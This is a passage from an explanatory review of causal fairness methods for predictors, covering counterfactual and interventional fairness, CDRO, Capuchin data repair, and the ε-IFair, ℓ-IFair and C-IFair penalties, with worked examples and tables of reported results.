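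The formula guarantees a limit on the loss but not CAPI fairness, since twins can get different predictions even if neither prediction is badly wrong. However, if the sensitive attribute A has an unlimited range, the worst-case loss is finite only if A has no overall effect on the prediction, which makes the predictor counterfactually fair. In practice, sensitive attributes have a limited range.

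For non-linear models, the paper gives an approximation whose error shrinks with the square of δ. Its last theorem shows that when the causal model is unknown, the trained predictor's worst-case loss approaches the best achievable as the dataset grows, provided the estimated distance approaches the true one. But the theorem assumes that one can estimate the distance, which is the hardest part of the problem.

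Ehyaei and colleagues tested the method, CDRO, using logistic regression and linear causal equations:

| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary → CDRO | Differs from twin, ordinary → CDRO | Differs from someone within 0.05, ordinary → CDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 79% → 73% | 2% → 0% | 5% → 4% |
| COMPAS | 68% → 66% | 22% → 1% | 26% → 5% |
| Linear | 69% → 66% | 38% → 3% | 40% → 4% |

CDRO did well on the COMPAS and linear data. On the linear data, it was both more accurate and fairer than CAPIFY had been with the same equations and type of classifier, and it came close to the best possible result for a classifier that treats twins alike.

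CDRO performed poorly on the Adult dataset, where it lowered accuracy by 6 points although there was very little unfairness to remove. Its accuracy ended up below the 75 per cent or so that one can usually get on Adult by predicting a low income for everybody. Ordinary logistic regression reached 79 per cent accuracy and treated 2 per cent of people differently from a twin, which is about as good as CAPIFY's result with a neural network. The choice of classifier apparently mattered more than the fairness method on this dataset, although the fitted causal equations may have differed between the two papers.

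A method that prepares for unrealistic populations may lose accuracy for no benefit. In the later paper *Designing Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization Using Structural Causal Optimal Transport*, Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi argue that training can balance caution and accuracy only if the set of populations contains realistic ones.

### If the equations are wrong

CAPIFY and CDRO both take the causal equations as given, and the researchers measured unfairness with the same equations. A mistake in the equations would therefore distort training and also hide the resulting unfairness.

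The 2025 paper's equations for Adult treat marital status as having no causes among the recorded variables, so neither sex nor age affects it. A woman's counterfactual twin therefore always has her marital status, and a classifier can rely on marital status to any degree without increasing its measured unfairness. Chikahara and colleagues treated every path from sex through marital status in the same dataset as unfair. By their standard, CDRO could be quite unfair even though its measured unfairness is 0 per cent.

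Even the direction of a few arrows in a causal graph can change who counts as similar. *Sequential Conditional Transport on Probabilistic Graphs for Interpretable Counterfactual Fairness* (2024) describes a simulated person with a score of 18.24 per cent. The counterfactual's score is 61.40 per cent under one causal graph and 56.34 per cent under another. The difference in treatment is large under both graphs, but each places a different person at distance 0 from the original.

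Like Chiappa's method, CAPIFY and CDRO assume that each background term is added on (additive noise), so subtraction recovers it exactly. This assumption rules out X = 2 − U for applicants with A = 1, because U would then be subtracted in one group and added in the other. But if skill is distributed symmetrically, nothing in the data justifies ruling that equation out.

In other cases the data can show that the assumption is false. Suppose that the true equation is X = 2A + (1 + A)U, so that skill counts double for applicants with A = 1. An applicant with A = 1 and a score of 4 has a skill of 1, and her twin scores 1. An employer who assumes additive noise would calculate a skill of 2 and a twin with a score of 2. The employer would have to treat her the same as a more skilled man. Scores in her group would vary twice as much as in the other group, which should alert the employer to the mistake.

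Ehyaei and colleagues acknowledge in the 2025 paper that additive noise may not capture every real causal relationship, and mention other families of equations from which one can recover the background terms. In their Loan data, the background term for education is inside an S-shaped function rather than added at the end. The 2024 paper extends the definition of causal distance to such equations by changing the background term directly, wherever it appears, but this still requires knowing the equation.

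## Interventional fairness: the same distribution of predictions under intervention

Comparing twins requires causal equations that data alone cannot supply. Interventional fairness avoids the problem by comparing whole populations instead. In its simplest form, it requires that

P(Ŷ = y | do(A = a)) = P(Ŷ = y | do(A = a′))

for every prediction y and all values a and a′. In the hiring example, predictions from the test score X average 2 if we set everyone's A to 1 and 0 if we set it to 0, so X violates the condition. The predictor U + 1 has mean 1 and variance 1 either way, so it satisfies the condition. No facts about a particular person appear after the bar, so there is no abduction step.

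### Origins in proxy discrimination

Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) proposed an earlier version in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*. They considered it hard to define an intervention on a person's race or gender, and impossible to carry one out in a randomised trial. They therefore intervened on a proxy P, such as a name or the languages spoken at home, which A affects but which should not influence the decision. A predictor avoids proxy discrimination if its predictions have the same distribution whatever value we give P.

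In a linear example, A affects both the proxy P and a feature X, and P also affects X, so that X = αA + βP + noise. A predictor based on X − βP removes the proxy's influence. If β is unknown, regressing X on P gives a biased estimate of it because A influences both. For example, if P = A + noise, α and β are 1, and A and both noise terms have variance 1, the regression estimates β as 1.5. The resulting predictor, X − 1.5P, falls by 0.5 whenever an intervention raises P by 1.

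A reviewer for NIPS, which published the paper, worried about the averaging. If a name affects past employment, a predictor could treat names equally on average and still discriminate by name among people with a particular employment history. Kilbertus and colleagues offer a variant that compares people with the same features, but they acknowledge that two such people may differ in unrecorded ways and that a true individual comparison needs counterfactuals.

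They also describe a sceptic who objects to every path from A to the prediction unless it passes through a "resolving variable", which is a variable that A affects in an acceptable way. Later papers call such variables admissible attributes.

### Admissible attributes

*Interventional Fairness* (Salimi, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which equal averages hide discrimination. Applicants choose between two departments at random, and half of them are qualified. One department admits only qualified men and the other only qualified women. The overall admission rate is 1/4 whether we set everyone's sex to male or to female. But if we also send everyone to the first department, it admits half of them when all are men and none when all are women.

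To catch such cases, Salimi and colleagues hold other variables fixed as well:

P(Ŷ = y | do(A = a), do(K = k)) = P(Ŷ = y | do(A = a′), do(K = k))

Salimi and colleagues' original definition of interventional fairness requires this for every set of variables K and all values k. The definition is so strict that it rules out even U + 1, which the employer computes as X − 2A + 1. If we set everyone's score to 3, the prediction is 4 with A = 0 and 2 with A = 1. They considered this too restrictive in practice, so they relaxed the definition to "justifiable fairness", which requires the equality only for sets K that contain all the admissible attributes.

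More recent work usually fixes only the admissible attributes. *Interventional Fairness on Partially Known Causal Graphs* (Zuo, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines interventional fairness this way, and this is now the usual meaning of the term. With no admissible attributes, the definition reduces to the simple equality at the start.

In the stylised Berkeley model, 59 per cent of applicants get in if we make everyone male and 45 per cent if we make everyone female, so admissions violate the simple version. If choice of department is admissible, admissions satisfy the definition, because sex makes no difference within a department. In the hiring example, making the test score admissible reverses both results. With everyone's score set to 3, X passes because it predicts 3 whatever A is, while U + 1 fails.

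Setting an attribute is not the same as comparing people who share it. Salimi and colleagues describe a college with these admissions:

| | Men admitted | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Department 1 | 10 of 10 | 40 of 50 |
| Department 2 | 40 of 90 | 10 of 50 |
| Whole college | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 |

Each department admits everyone who is qualified, and half of each sex is qualified. Men do better in both departments, which looks like discrimination, but the men who chose Department 1 all happened to be qualified. If every applicant had to apply there, it would admit half of the men and half of the women, so the college is fair when department is admissible.

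### How much causal knowledge it needs

Counterfactual fairness generally requires knowing the full equations of the causal model. For interventional fairness, knowing the parts of the causal graph that identify an adjustment set is enough. An adjustment set is the set of variables to control for when estimating an intervention's effect from observational data. The predictor is a known function of the features, so the only unknown is how the features would be distributed under the intervention.

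In Loftus and colleagues' example with a common cause, people with A = a have an average outcome of 1.5a, but setting A = a gives an average of a. Adjusting for the common cause recovers the second average from observational data. Among people with A = a whose common cause equals c, the average outcome is a + c. Averaging this over everyone's values of c, which have mean 0, gives a. The calculation requires data on the common cause but no assumption about individual twins.

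If nothing influences A, even this adjustment is unnecessary, because setting A = a gives the same distribution as observing it. If there are also no admissible attributes, interventional fairness is the same as demographic parity.

However, data without any causal graph are not enough to tell whether a predictor discriminates. Kilbertus and colleagues proved that two causal graphs can generate identical data even though the most accurate predictor discriminates under only one of them. Zuo and colleagues also assume that no unrecorded variable influences two or more recorded ones.

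### Repairing the training data

Salimi and colleagues enforce their definition by changing the training data. The user of their system, Capuchin, marks which attributes are admissible. The system then adds and deletes records until, among people with the same admissible attributes, the outcome is unrelated to A and to every inadmissible attribute.

Suppose 100 men and 100 women share the same education, occupation and working hours, and 40 of the men and 20 of the women have high incomes. The simplest repair gives both groups the overall rate of 30 per cent. Sex then no longer helps predict income, so a classifier that fits the repaired data well bases its predictions only on admissible attributes. Such a classifier is fair whatever the causal graph is.

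Finding the smallest sufficient change is computationally hard, so Capuchin approximates it. One method treats each possible record as a true-or-false variable and uses a logic solver. Another factorises tables of counts. *OTClean* (2024) builds on the factorisation method and looks for the repair that changes records' values as little as possible.

On Adult, Salimi and colleagues allowed sex to affect income through education, occupation and working hours, but not directly or through marital status. They measured discrimination by comparing the odds of a favourable prediction for men and women with the same admissible attributes. A partial repair removed almost half of the discrimination and lowered accuracy by 1 per cent. On COMPAS, they treated prior convictions, the severity of the charge and age as admissible, and all the repair methods reduced discrimination. *Capuchin* (2019), the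 extended version of the paper, reports that repair sometimes raised accuracy on test data by preventing overfitting.

On Adult, classifiers trained on repaired data were also much more accurate than classifiers trained on the admissible attributes alone. After a perfect repair, an ideal classifier would use only the admissible attributes, so Salimi and colleagues attribute the extra accuracy to the repair being approximate, which let the classifiers make some use of the other attributes. In most cases, the remaining discrimination was not statistically significant.

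*Through the Data Management Lens* (2021) tested 18 variants of fair classification methods on Adult, COMPAS and German Credit. Salimi and colleagues' repair reduced the total effect of the sensitive attribute on predictions in all three datasets, while non-causal methods often increased it. Fairer methods generally lost accuracy, and lost more when the ordinary classifier scored badly on the kind of fairness they targeted.

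### Counterfactual fairness implies interventional fairness

When there are no admissible attributes, every counterfactually fair predictor is also interventionally fair. The proof averages over people:

1. Take everyone with features x and A = a. Counterfactual fairness says that their chance of getting prediction y stays the same if we set their A to any other value.
2. The chance of prediction y across the whole population under do(A = a′) is the average of these chances over all such groups, weighted by each group's share of the population.
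3. The shares describe people as they actually are, so they do not depend on a′. By step 1, the chances do not depend on a′ either.
4. The average is therefore the same for every a′, which is what interventional fairness requires.

The proof does not extend to admissible attributes. The predictor U + 1 is counterfactually fair, but it violates interventional fairness when the test score is admissible.

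### Why the converse fails

Intervening on the protected attribute A can change every individual's prediction while leaving the distribution of predictions the same. Suppose an unrecorded background variable Z is +1 or −1 with equal chance, and a recorded feature equals Z when A = 1 and −Z when A = 0. The employer uses this feature as the prediction, with +1 meaning "hire" and −1 meaning "reject".

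Under do(A = 1), the employer hires the half of applicants with Z = +1. Under do(A = 0), it hires the half with Z = −1. The distribution of predictions is the same under both interventions, so the employer satisfies interventional fairness. But every applicant would have received the opposite decision with the other value of A.

Now consider a rival model in which the feature always equals Z:

| Applicants | Flipping model, A = 0 | Flipping model, A = 1 | Rival model, A = 0 | Rival model, A = 1 |
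|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half with Z = +1 | Reject | Hire | Hire | Hire |
| Half with Z = −1 | Hire | Reject | Reject | Reject |

In the rival model, A has no effect on anyone. But in both models, half of the people with each value of A have a feature of +1, and the same is true if an experimenter assigns A. So even unlimited data on A and the feature, whether observational or experimental, would not let us distinguish an employer whose decisions all depend on A from one whose decisions never do.

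Counterfactual fairness does distinguish the two models, but applying it requires already knowing which one is true. In the flipping model, an applicant with A = 1 and a feature of +1 must have Z = +1, so her feature would have been −1 if A had been different.

Even counterfactual fairness can miss a reversal that can't be detected from the features. In another of Salimi and colleagues' examples, a college tosses a hidden coin for each applicant, then admits men on one result and women on the other. The decision about each applicant therefore depends on sex. But nothing in an applicant's record reveals the coin toss, so the applicant and the counterfactual twin both have a 1/2 chance of admission, which satisfies Kusner and colleagues' definition. Salimi and colleagues report that Kusner and colleagues confirmed this.

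### What it means for an individual

*Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* (Chikahara, 2026) describes interventional fairness as a group-level notion. It guarantees that a person about whom we know nothing has the same chance of each prediction whichever value of A we give them. If strength is admissible, this holds at any fixed level of strength. But it does not guarantee that a particular applicant would have received the same prediction with another value of A.

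For yes-or-no decisions, interventional fairness without admissible attributes limits how many people's decisions can flip. If the employer hires 5 per cent of applicants under either intervention, at most 5 per cent can gain an offer when A changes and at most 5 per cent can lose one, so at least 90 per cent would get the same decision. But if the employer hires 50 per cent, everyone's decision could flip.

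By the proof above, a predictor that fails the simple version of interventional fairness also fails counterfactual fairness. In the Berkeley model, the gap of 14 percentage points means that, whatever the equations are, at least 14 per cent of applicants would have received a different decision if their sex had been different. An auditor can therefore use interventional fairness to detect unfairness to individuals, but not to rule it out.

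One defence of the definition is that exact cancellation is unlikely to happen by chance. Salimi and colleagues note that their original, stricter definition does protect individuals under faithfulness, the assumption that effects never cancel exactly. But Kilbertus and colleagues had pointed out two years earlier that such cancellations arise naturally when people design predictors, as with the −2A in X − 2A + 1.

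The equation for the score determines whether that cancellation helps individuals. Under the original equation, twins get the same prediction. Under the rival equation for applicants with A = 1, X = 2 − U with skill distributed symmetrically, the applicant with a score of 3 still gets a prediction of 2, but her twin gets 0. The predictor is interventionally fair in both cases, and the employer cannot tell from the scores which equation is correct. The practical argument for using interventional fairness instead of an individual standard is that the employer can check it without choosing between equations that fit the data equally well. Methods such as ε-IFair, which penalise violations during training, rely on this when even the graph is only partly known.

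## ε-IFair, ℓ-IFair and C-IFair: penalties for a partly known causal graph

The "IF" in these names stands for interventional fairness, the population-level standard, not individual fairness. All three methods penalise violations of interventional fairness when the modeller knows only part of the causal graph. Zuo and colleagues introduced ε-IFair in 2024. Li, Liu and colleagues proposed an alternative in *A Local Method for Satisfying Interventional Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graphs* (2024) but did not name it. Chikahara called it ℓ-IFair in the 2026 paper that introduces C-IFair.

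### Why data leave some arrows undirected

Suppose a university predicts which students will pass a course, and A is disability. Its records show that disability is more common among poor students. Poverty may cause disability, through bad housing or health care, or disability may cause poverty, by limiting what people can earn. Both graphs fit the same correlation, so data on these two variables alone cannot determine which way the arrow points.

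A third variable sometimes helps determine which way the arrows point. Suppose M is linked to both X and Z, which have no direct link to each other. If M passes an influence from one to the other, or causes both, then X and Z are correlated overall but unrelated among people with the same M. If X and Z both affect M, they are unrelated overall but correlated among people with the same M. For example, if a college admits students for either good grades or sporting talent, an admitted student with bad grades is likely to be good at sport. Data can therefore distinguish this last arrangement, called a collider, from the others, but cannot tell the others apart. In Chikahara's hiring example, sex and education both affect a physical test score and have no direct link, so the direction of both arrows can be inferred from data.

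The result is a graph called a CPDAG, in which some edges have a direction and others do not. Background knowledge can orient more of them, such as the knowledge that exam results do not affect age. One new direction may also determine others. If we learn that X affects M, and the data have ruled out a collider at M, then M must affect Z. A graph that includes all the directions that follow from such knowledge is called an MPDAG.

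Software can learn these graphs from data. The PC algorithm tests which variables are independent once others are held fixed, and greedy equivalence search looks for the graph with the best score. All three fairness methods start from such a graph and assume that no unrecorded variable influences two recorded ones. Stronger assumptions, such as additive noise, can sometimes determine the direction of the remaining arrows, but these methods are designed to work without those assumptions.

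An undirected edge at A can change whether a model is judged fair. Suppose 100 of 200 students are poor, and 50 of the poor students and 20 of the others have a disability. The university's model ignores disability and predicts a 60 per cent chance of passing for poor students and 80 per cent for the rest. Its predictions average 65.7 per cent for students with a disability and 72.3 per cent for those without.

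If disability causes poverty and nothing causes disability, this gap of 6.6 points is the effect of A on the predictions. If poverty causes disability, setting everyone's disability status would not change poverty, so predictions would average 70 per cent whichever status was set. The model is then interventionally fair.

Inverse weighting gives the second answer from the data. It weights each student by one divided by the probability of their disability status given their poverty status. A student with a disability counts five times if they are not poor (1/0.2) and twice if they are (1/0.5). There are 20 students with a disability who are not poor and 50 who are, so after weighting each group counts as 100 students, and the average prediction across both is 70 per cent. The same weighting also gives 70 per cent for students without a disability. Poverty is the adjustment set here. The direct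 causes of A always form an adjustment set if the data record all of them, so to estimate the effect of A, a modeller only needs to find the direction of the arrows that touch A.

### Why using only non-descendants is wasteful

A modeller can avoid estimating any effect by using only variables that are non-descendants of A in every graph consistent with the data. As with counterfactual fairness, any prediction based only on these variables is fair.

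There are often few such variables, or none. Zuo and colleagues tested their method on a credit dataset with age as the sensitive attribute. Every other feature was a possible or certain descendant of age, so using only definite non-descendants gave them no model.

Li and colleagues give an example in which using only known non-descendants of A discards useful information. Let X₁ = A + U₁, X₂ = A + U₂ and Y = 2X₁ + X₂ + E. The data on A, X₁ and X₂ don't determine the direction of either edge at A, so neither feature is certain to be a non-descendant, and the model has to predict the average for everybody. But if A does affect both features, X₁ − X₂ equals U₁ − U₂, which is unrelated to A and still helps predict Y.

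The table gives the errors when A is 0 or 1 with equal probability and every other term has a variance of 1. Each predictor also includes a constant that makes its average error zero. The last two columns show how much an intervention on A changes the average prediction under two graphs that fit the data on A, X₁ and X₂ equally well.

| Predictor | Mean squared error | Gap if A affects both features | Gap if X₁ affects A and A affects X₂ |
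|---|---|---|---|
| Same for everyone | 8.25 | 0 | 0 |
| ½(X₁ − X₂) | 7.75 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2X₁ + X₂ − 3A | 3.25 | 0 | 2 |
| 2X₁ + X₂ | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Under the first graph, a modeller who uses A and its descendants can remove more than half of the error without making the predictor unfair. Under the second, A does not affect X₁, so the subtraction that cancels A's effect under the first graph makes the predictor unfair. A modeller who uses descendants therefore has to decide how to handle the graphs they cannot rule out.

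### ε-IFair: simulating each intervention

Zuo and colleagues relax the requirement of identical distributions. A predictor is ε-approximately interventionally fair if, for every prediction y,

|P(Ŷ = y | do(A = a)) − P(Ŷ = y | do(A = a′))| ≤ ε

If ε is 0.05, the share of people approved may differ by up to 5 percentage points between the two interventions. If some attributes are admissible, the condition must hold when the interventions fix those attributes too.

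The method has five steps:

1. Learn a partly directed graph of A and the features, leaving out the outcome, and add background knowledge.
2. Sort the variables into groups, so that undirected arrows run only within a group and all arrows between groups have a direction.
3. Fit a distribution for each group given its direct causes.
4. Set A to a and generate artificial people by drawing from these distributions in causal order. Do the same for a′.
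5. Train a neural network on the real data to minimise its prediction loss plus λ times the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between its predictions for the two artificial populations.

The grouping makes many undirected edges harmless. In the graph for a dataset of 395 Portuguese school students, the edges among the mother's job, the mother's education and the father's education have no known direction. The method draws all three variables together from one joint distribution, so their causal order does not matter.

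The user of ε-IFair chooses λ rather than ε, and the resulting ε depends on the data and the model. Zuo and colleagues tried values of λ from 0 to 100 in their simulations and up to 250 on the student data. The penalty is based on MMD, while the definition limits the difference in probabilities, so even a known value of the penalty does not translate directly into an ε. A lender who had to keep the gap under 5 percentage points would need to train the model with several values of λ and measure the gap each time.

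This way of calculating the effect of A works only if no undirected arrow touches A. Otherwise, Zuo and colleagues list the graphs produced by each valid orientation of those arrows and penalise the average unfairness across them. In the university example, the two graphs give gaps of 6.6 and 0 points, so the average is 3.3. The average can be much lower than the unfairness under the true graph. In one of their test cases, which had nine valid graphs, an average of 0.01 could mean unfairness of 0.09 under the true graph and 0 under the others. Averaging also gives every orientation equal weight, which nothing in the data justifies.

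Zuo and colleagues plot error against unfairness. The model that used only definite non-descendants had unfairness close to zero but made much worse predictions. For some values of λ, ε-IFair was nearly as fair as that model and nearly as accurate as the Full model, which uses every feature with no penalty.

The main simulations started from the correct partly directed graph, with enough background knowledge added to calculate the effect of A. Tests with learned graphs of 10 and 20 variables produced similar curves. The test set for the student data contained only 19 girls and 20 boys, which the paper acknowledges makes the unfairness score unreliable.

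### ℓ-IFair: the worst case over possible causes of A

Li and colleagues wanted a method that works when undirected edges touch A. They list only the possible sets of direct causes of A, rather than whole graphs, because each set gives one way to calculate the effect.

Suppose undirected edges link A to B and to C, and B and C are not linked to each other. The direct causes of A could be B alone, C alone, or neither. B and C can't both be causes, because A would then be a collider, which would have been detectable from the data. When background knowledge has oriented some edges, the method also rejects any set of direct causes that would create a directed cycle.

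For each possible set of causes, the method models each person's probability of having A = 1, then uses inverse probability weighting to estimate τ, the effect of A on the current prediction for each person. The penalty is λ times the average amount by which |τ| exceeds a tolerance C, using the set of causes that makes this average largest. Training alternates between updating the effect estimates and updating the predictor.

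If the true causes of A are on the list and the estimates are right, the true unfairness is at most the worst case. The average gives no such limit. But under the worst-case penalty, the predictor must also be fair under graphs that are false. If poverty causes disability, the university's model is already fair, but the worst-case penalty still counts a gap of 6.6 points and pushes the model to rely less on poverty. The average would count half of that gap.

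Raising the tolerance C lowered the prediction error in their simulations and raised unfairness. Raising λ had the opposite effect.

### Do the per-person estimates protect individuals?

An effect estimate for each person is not an individual guarantee. In the hiring example, nothing affects A and skill follows a normal distribution. Inverse weighting gives each applicant a contribution of twice their prediction if A = 1 and minus twice their prediction if A = 0. With the test score X as the predictor, these contributions average 2 across all applicants, which is the correct effect of A.

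Li and colleagues obtain τ by training a second model to predict each person's contribution from their features. Here the only feature is the score. Among applicants who score 3, 98 per cent have A = 1, so their contributions average about 5.8. Among those who score 1, the two groups are equally common and the contributions average 0. Yet the gap between each applicant and their counterfactual twin is 2. The individual estimates are wrong because A affects the score, so sorting people by score also partly sorts them by A.

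The same problem affects fair predictors. Under the counterfactually fair predictor U + 1, the contributions average 0 over all applicants, but the estimate for those who score 3 is about 3.8. A penalty on the size of each estimate would therefore push the model away from U + 1, even though it treats every applicant exactly like their twin.

The modeller could estimate τ using only features that A does not affect. Chikahara's term for τ, "conditional average treatment effect", would then be accurate, because τ would be the average effect among people who share those features. Opposite effects can still cancel out in such an average. In the hiring example, A affects every feature, so all applicants would get the same estimate. Under the rival equation X = 2 − U for applicants with A = 1, that estimate is 0 for the predictor X − 2A + 1, even though the predictor treats twins differently.

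Li and colleagues evaluate unfairness with a score that is closer to an individual standard than their penalty is. The score is the root mean squared difference between predictions under do(A = a) and do(A = a′), which requires matching each prediction under one intervention with a prediction under the other. Their Oracle model, which uses only true non-descendants of A, scores exactly zero in the simulations. A zero score is possible there only if the matched predictions share the same background terms, which makes them predictions for twins. A predictor could have an MMD of zero and still score badly on this measure.

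### C-IFair: a graph of clusters

Learning a graph of many variables requires many statistical tests, and mistakes accumulate. Chikahara therefore groups variables into clusters and learns a graph of the clusters. In the hiring example, sex and nationality form one cluster, the physical test scores another and the medical results a third. Clustering reduces the number of tests, and the reduction grows exponentially with the number of links each variable has.

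Clusters can suggest effects that do not exist. Suppose sex affects grip strength but not running speed, and running speed affects the medical results but grip strength does not. If grip strength and running speed are in the same cluster, the graph contains a path from sex through the physical tests to the medical results, even though sex does not affect those results. The learned graph therefore comes with notes that record, for each chain of three clusters, whether an association passes through the middle one.

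The method then works as follows:

1. List the possible sets of clusters that directly cause A, using the notes to exclude impossible ones.
2. Add further clusters to a set where the notes show that it would not be enough for adjustment. If this can't be settled, split the troublesome clusters into single variables and learn the graph again.
3. For each adjustment set, use inverse weighting to estimate the distribution of predictions under each value of A.
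4. Add up the MMDs between these distributions, and penalise the largest total over the adjustment sets.

With several sensitive attributes, comparing every pair of values would be slow. For example, three yes-or-no attributes have eight combinations and 28 pairs. Chikahara instead compares each distribution with the average of all eight. The total is the same up to a constant factor, for the same reason that the sum of squared differences between all pairs of numbers is proportional to the sum of their squared distances from the mean.

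The user has to choose clusters that do not form a causal cycle. In a test that deliberately used clusters violating this rule, C-IFair lost its lead but still performed about as well as the simpler baselines.

### Accuracy and unfairness in Chikahara's tests

Chikahara compared all three methods on simulated data and on real datasets. The table shows results for the smallest linear simulation, which has 15 variables in five clusters, and for the Adult income data, with sex and race as sensitive attributes. Unfairness is an MMD in both cases. Figures are means ± standard deviations over 20 datasets for the simulation and 20 random seeds for Adult.

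| Model | Simulation, RMSE | Simulation, unfairness | Adult, AUC | Adult, unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.523 ± 0.195 | 0.259 ± 0.129 | 0.874 ± 0.004 | 0.030 ± 0.024 |
| Unaware | 0.774 ± 0.154 | 0.071 ± 0.059 | 0.805 ± 0.049 | 0.018 ± 0.014 |
| ε-IFair | 0.647 ± 0.030 | 0.069 ± 0.031 | 0.812 ± 0.006 | 0.015 ± 0.012 |
| ℓ-IFair | 0.875 ± 0.028 | 0.069 ± 0.081 | 0.764 ± 0.002 | 0.015 ± 0.008 |
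| C-IFair | 0.643 ± 0.127 | 0.060 ± 0.054 | 0.829 ± 0.021 | 0.014 ± 0.010 |
| Oracle | 0.957 ± 0.037 | 0.000 ± 0.000 | 0.709 ± 0.009 | 0.000 ± 0.000 |

In the simulation, C-IFair removed 77 per cent of the Full model's unfairness and raised RMSE by 23 per cent. ε-IFair removed 73 per cent and raised RMSE by 24 per cent. The Oracle model, which uses only non-descendants, had an RMSE 83 per cent higher than the Full model's, so allowing a little unfairness avoided much of the loss in accuracy.

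Deleting A also removed 73 per cent of the unfairness. Compared with deleting A, the penalties mostly improved accuracy at a similar level of fairness, since ε-IFair and C-IFair can use A to offset its own effects. This advantage is probably due in part to the simulation, in which Chikahara made the direct effect of A on the outcome five times as strong as the effects of other variables. The figures for the Unaware model may also be unreliable, because the paper gives exactly the same RMSE and standard deviation for ten clusters as for five, which looks like a copying error.

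C-IFair has the best averages of the three methods, but its lead over ε-IFair in the simulation is only 0.004 in RMSE and 0.009 in unfairness, far less than one standard deviation. These standard deviations partly reflect how much the simulated datasets differ in difficulty, so a small lead could still be real if it recurred on most of them. The paper does not report the differences for each dataset, so we can't tell whether it did. The gap between ℓ-IFair and the other two is much clearer, at least on RMSE. On Adult, all the penalised models have almost the same unfairness, so they differ mainly in accuracy.

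The loss in AUC varied a lot between datasets. On German Credit, C-IFair reduced unfairness from 0.173 to 0.065 while lowering AUC only from 0.762 to 0.760. On OULAD, a dataset of Open University students with disability as the sensitive attribute, it reduced unfairness from 0.061 to 0.001 and AUC from 0.697 to 0.660. Nobody knows the true causal graph for these datasets, so the unfairness scores rely on graphs from earlier papers.

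Declaring one cluster admissible lets the model use some effects of A freely, but this did not consistently reduce the loss of accuracy. In linear simulations with 5, 10 and 15 clusters, C-IFair raised RMSE by 39, 5 and 11 per cent with an admissible cluster, and by 23, 37 and 21 per cent without one.

### Wrong arrows matter more than missing directions

Chikahara also gave each method the correct partly directed graph instead of one learned from data. The correct graph still has the undirected edges that would remain even with perfect data, so any improvement comes from removing mistakes in the learned graph. The table shows unfairness in the linear simulations.

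| Method | 5 clusters, learned graph | 5 clusters, correct graph | 15 clusters, learned graph | 15 clusters, correct graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε-IFair | 0.069 ± 0.031 | 0.012 ± 0.003 | 0.040 ± 0.011 | 0.018 ± 0.005 |
| ℓ-IFair | 0.069 ± 0.081 | 0.019 ± 0.009 | 0.052 ± 0.052 | 0.010 ± 0.002 |
| C-IFair | 0.060 ± 0.054 | 0.021 ± 0.008 | 0.020 ± 0.036 | 0.013 ± 0.006 |

In the test with five clusters, replacing the learned graph with the correct one removed between 65 and 83 per cent of the remaining unfairness. RMSE hardly changed for ε-IFair and ℓ-IFair and fell for C-IFair. Most of the remaining unfairness therefore came from errors in the learned graph. These methods were designed to handle arrows without a direction, but wrong or missing arrows do more damage. Once every method had the correct graph, C-IFair was also no longer fairer than the others in this test.

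A penalty based on a bad graph can make a model less fair than having no penalty. In a denser simulation with 15 clusters, ε-IFair had an unfairness of 0.302, about five times that of the Full model (0.061), and was no more accurate. Chikahara attributes this to undirected edges at A, which violate the method's main assumption. But with the correct graph, ε-IFair's unfairness fell to 0.108, so errors in the learned graph must also have contributed.

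Li and colleagues measured how often their method finds the correct adjustment sets. With no background knowledge, 44 per cent of the sets it found were correct, and it found 27 per cent of the correct ones. When they supplied the true direction of half the arrows, these figures rose to 74 and 40 per cent. The worst-case penalty's guarantee requires the true set to be on the method's list, which it usually wasn't in these tests.

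Their results also depended on how many variables directly affect A. Their method's unfairness was 0.035 with none and 0.103 with four. Attributes such as sex and race are usually closer to the first case, since little in a dataset could cause them. If nothing causes A and no attribute is admissible, interventional fairness is the same as demographic parity, which requires no causal graph. None of the three papers uses a demographic parity method as a baseline, so they do not show whether the causal methods do better than one in such cases.

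### Why the papers rank the methods differently

Li and colleagues report that their method is more accurate than ε-IFair, but Chikahara finds it less accurate in the simulation above and on Adult. The table gives Li and colleagues' results on three datasets. The sensitive attribute is race for COMPAS, sex for Adult and disability for OULAD.

| Dataset | Measure | Full | ε-IFair | ℓ-IFair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
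| COMPAS | RMSE | 0.256 ± 0.022 | 0.235 ± 0.091 | 0.219 ± 0.020 |
| COMPAS | Unfairness | 0.273 ± 0.048 | 0.190 ± 0.120 | 0.179 ± 0.011 |
| Adult | RMSE | 0.433 ± 0.024 | 0.413 ± 0.010 | 0.375 ± 0.019 |
| Adult | Unfairness | 0.506 ± 0.021 | 0.155 ± 0.009 | 0.171 ± 0.021 |
| OULAD | RMSE | 0.502 ± 0.041 | 0.499 ± 0.041 | 0.491 ± 0.040 |
| OULAD | Unfairness | 0.088 ± 0.024 | 0.027 ± 0.020 | 0.024 ± 0.018 |

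Some of the disagreement may come from tuning. Chikahara used validation data to choose λ for C-IFair from a range of values, and gave ε-IFair the range from the ε-IFair paper, but ran ℓ-IFair at the default setting of its published code. Since λ and C both shift the balance between accuracy and fairness, a result at one default setting is weak evidence of the best ℓ-IFair can do.

Tuning may not explain everything, though. In the five-cluster simulation, ε-IFair and ℓ-IFair have the same average unfairness, 0.069, but their RMSEs are 0.647 and 0.875. Chikahara scored unfairness by MMD, which favours ε-IFair and C-IFair because both penalise MMD directly. ℓ-IFair penalises the size of an effect estimate for each person, and as the hiring example showed, that can discourage predictors with no unfairness. ℓ-IFair could therefore lose more accuracy for the same MMD.

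The tasks differed as well. Li and colleagues wrote their formulas for one yes-or-no sensitive attribute and used simulated datasets of 1,000 people. Chikahara used 5,000 people and three sensitive attributes at once. On Adult, one paper protected sex and reported RMSE, and the other protected sex and race and reported AUC. A model that ranks people well but predicts too high a value for everyone can have a good AUC and a poor RMSE.

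Li and colleagues also overstate their lead. They say that their method beats ε-IFair on both error and unfairness in all scenarios, but their own tables contain exceptions:

- With 30 variables and the lower noise level, ε-IFair had an RMSE of 0.589 against 0.597.
- When nothing affects A, it had an RMSE of 0.633 against 0.635.
- In classification with 30 variables, its unfairness was 0.068 against 0.069.
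- On Adult, its unfairness was 0.155 against 0.171.

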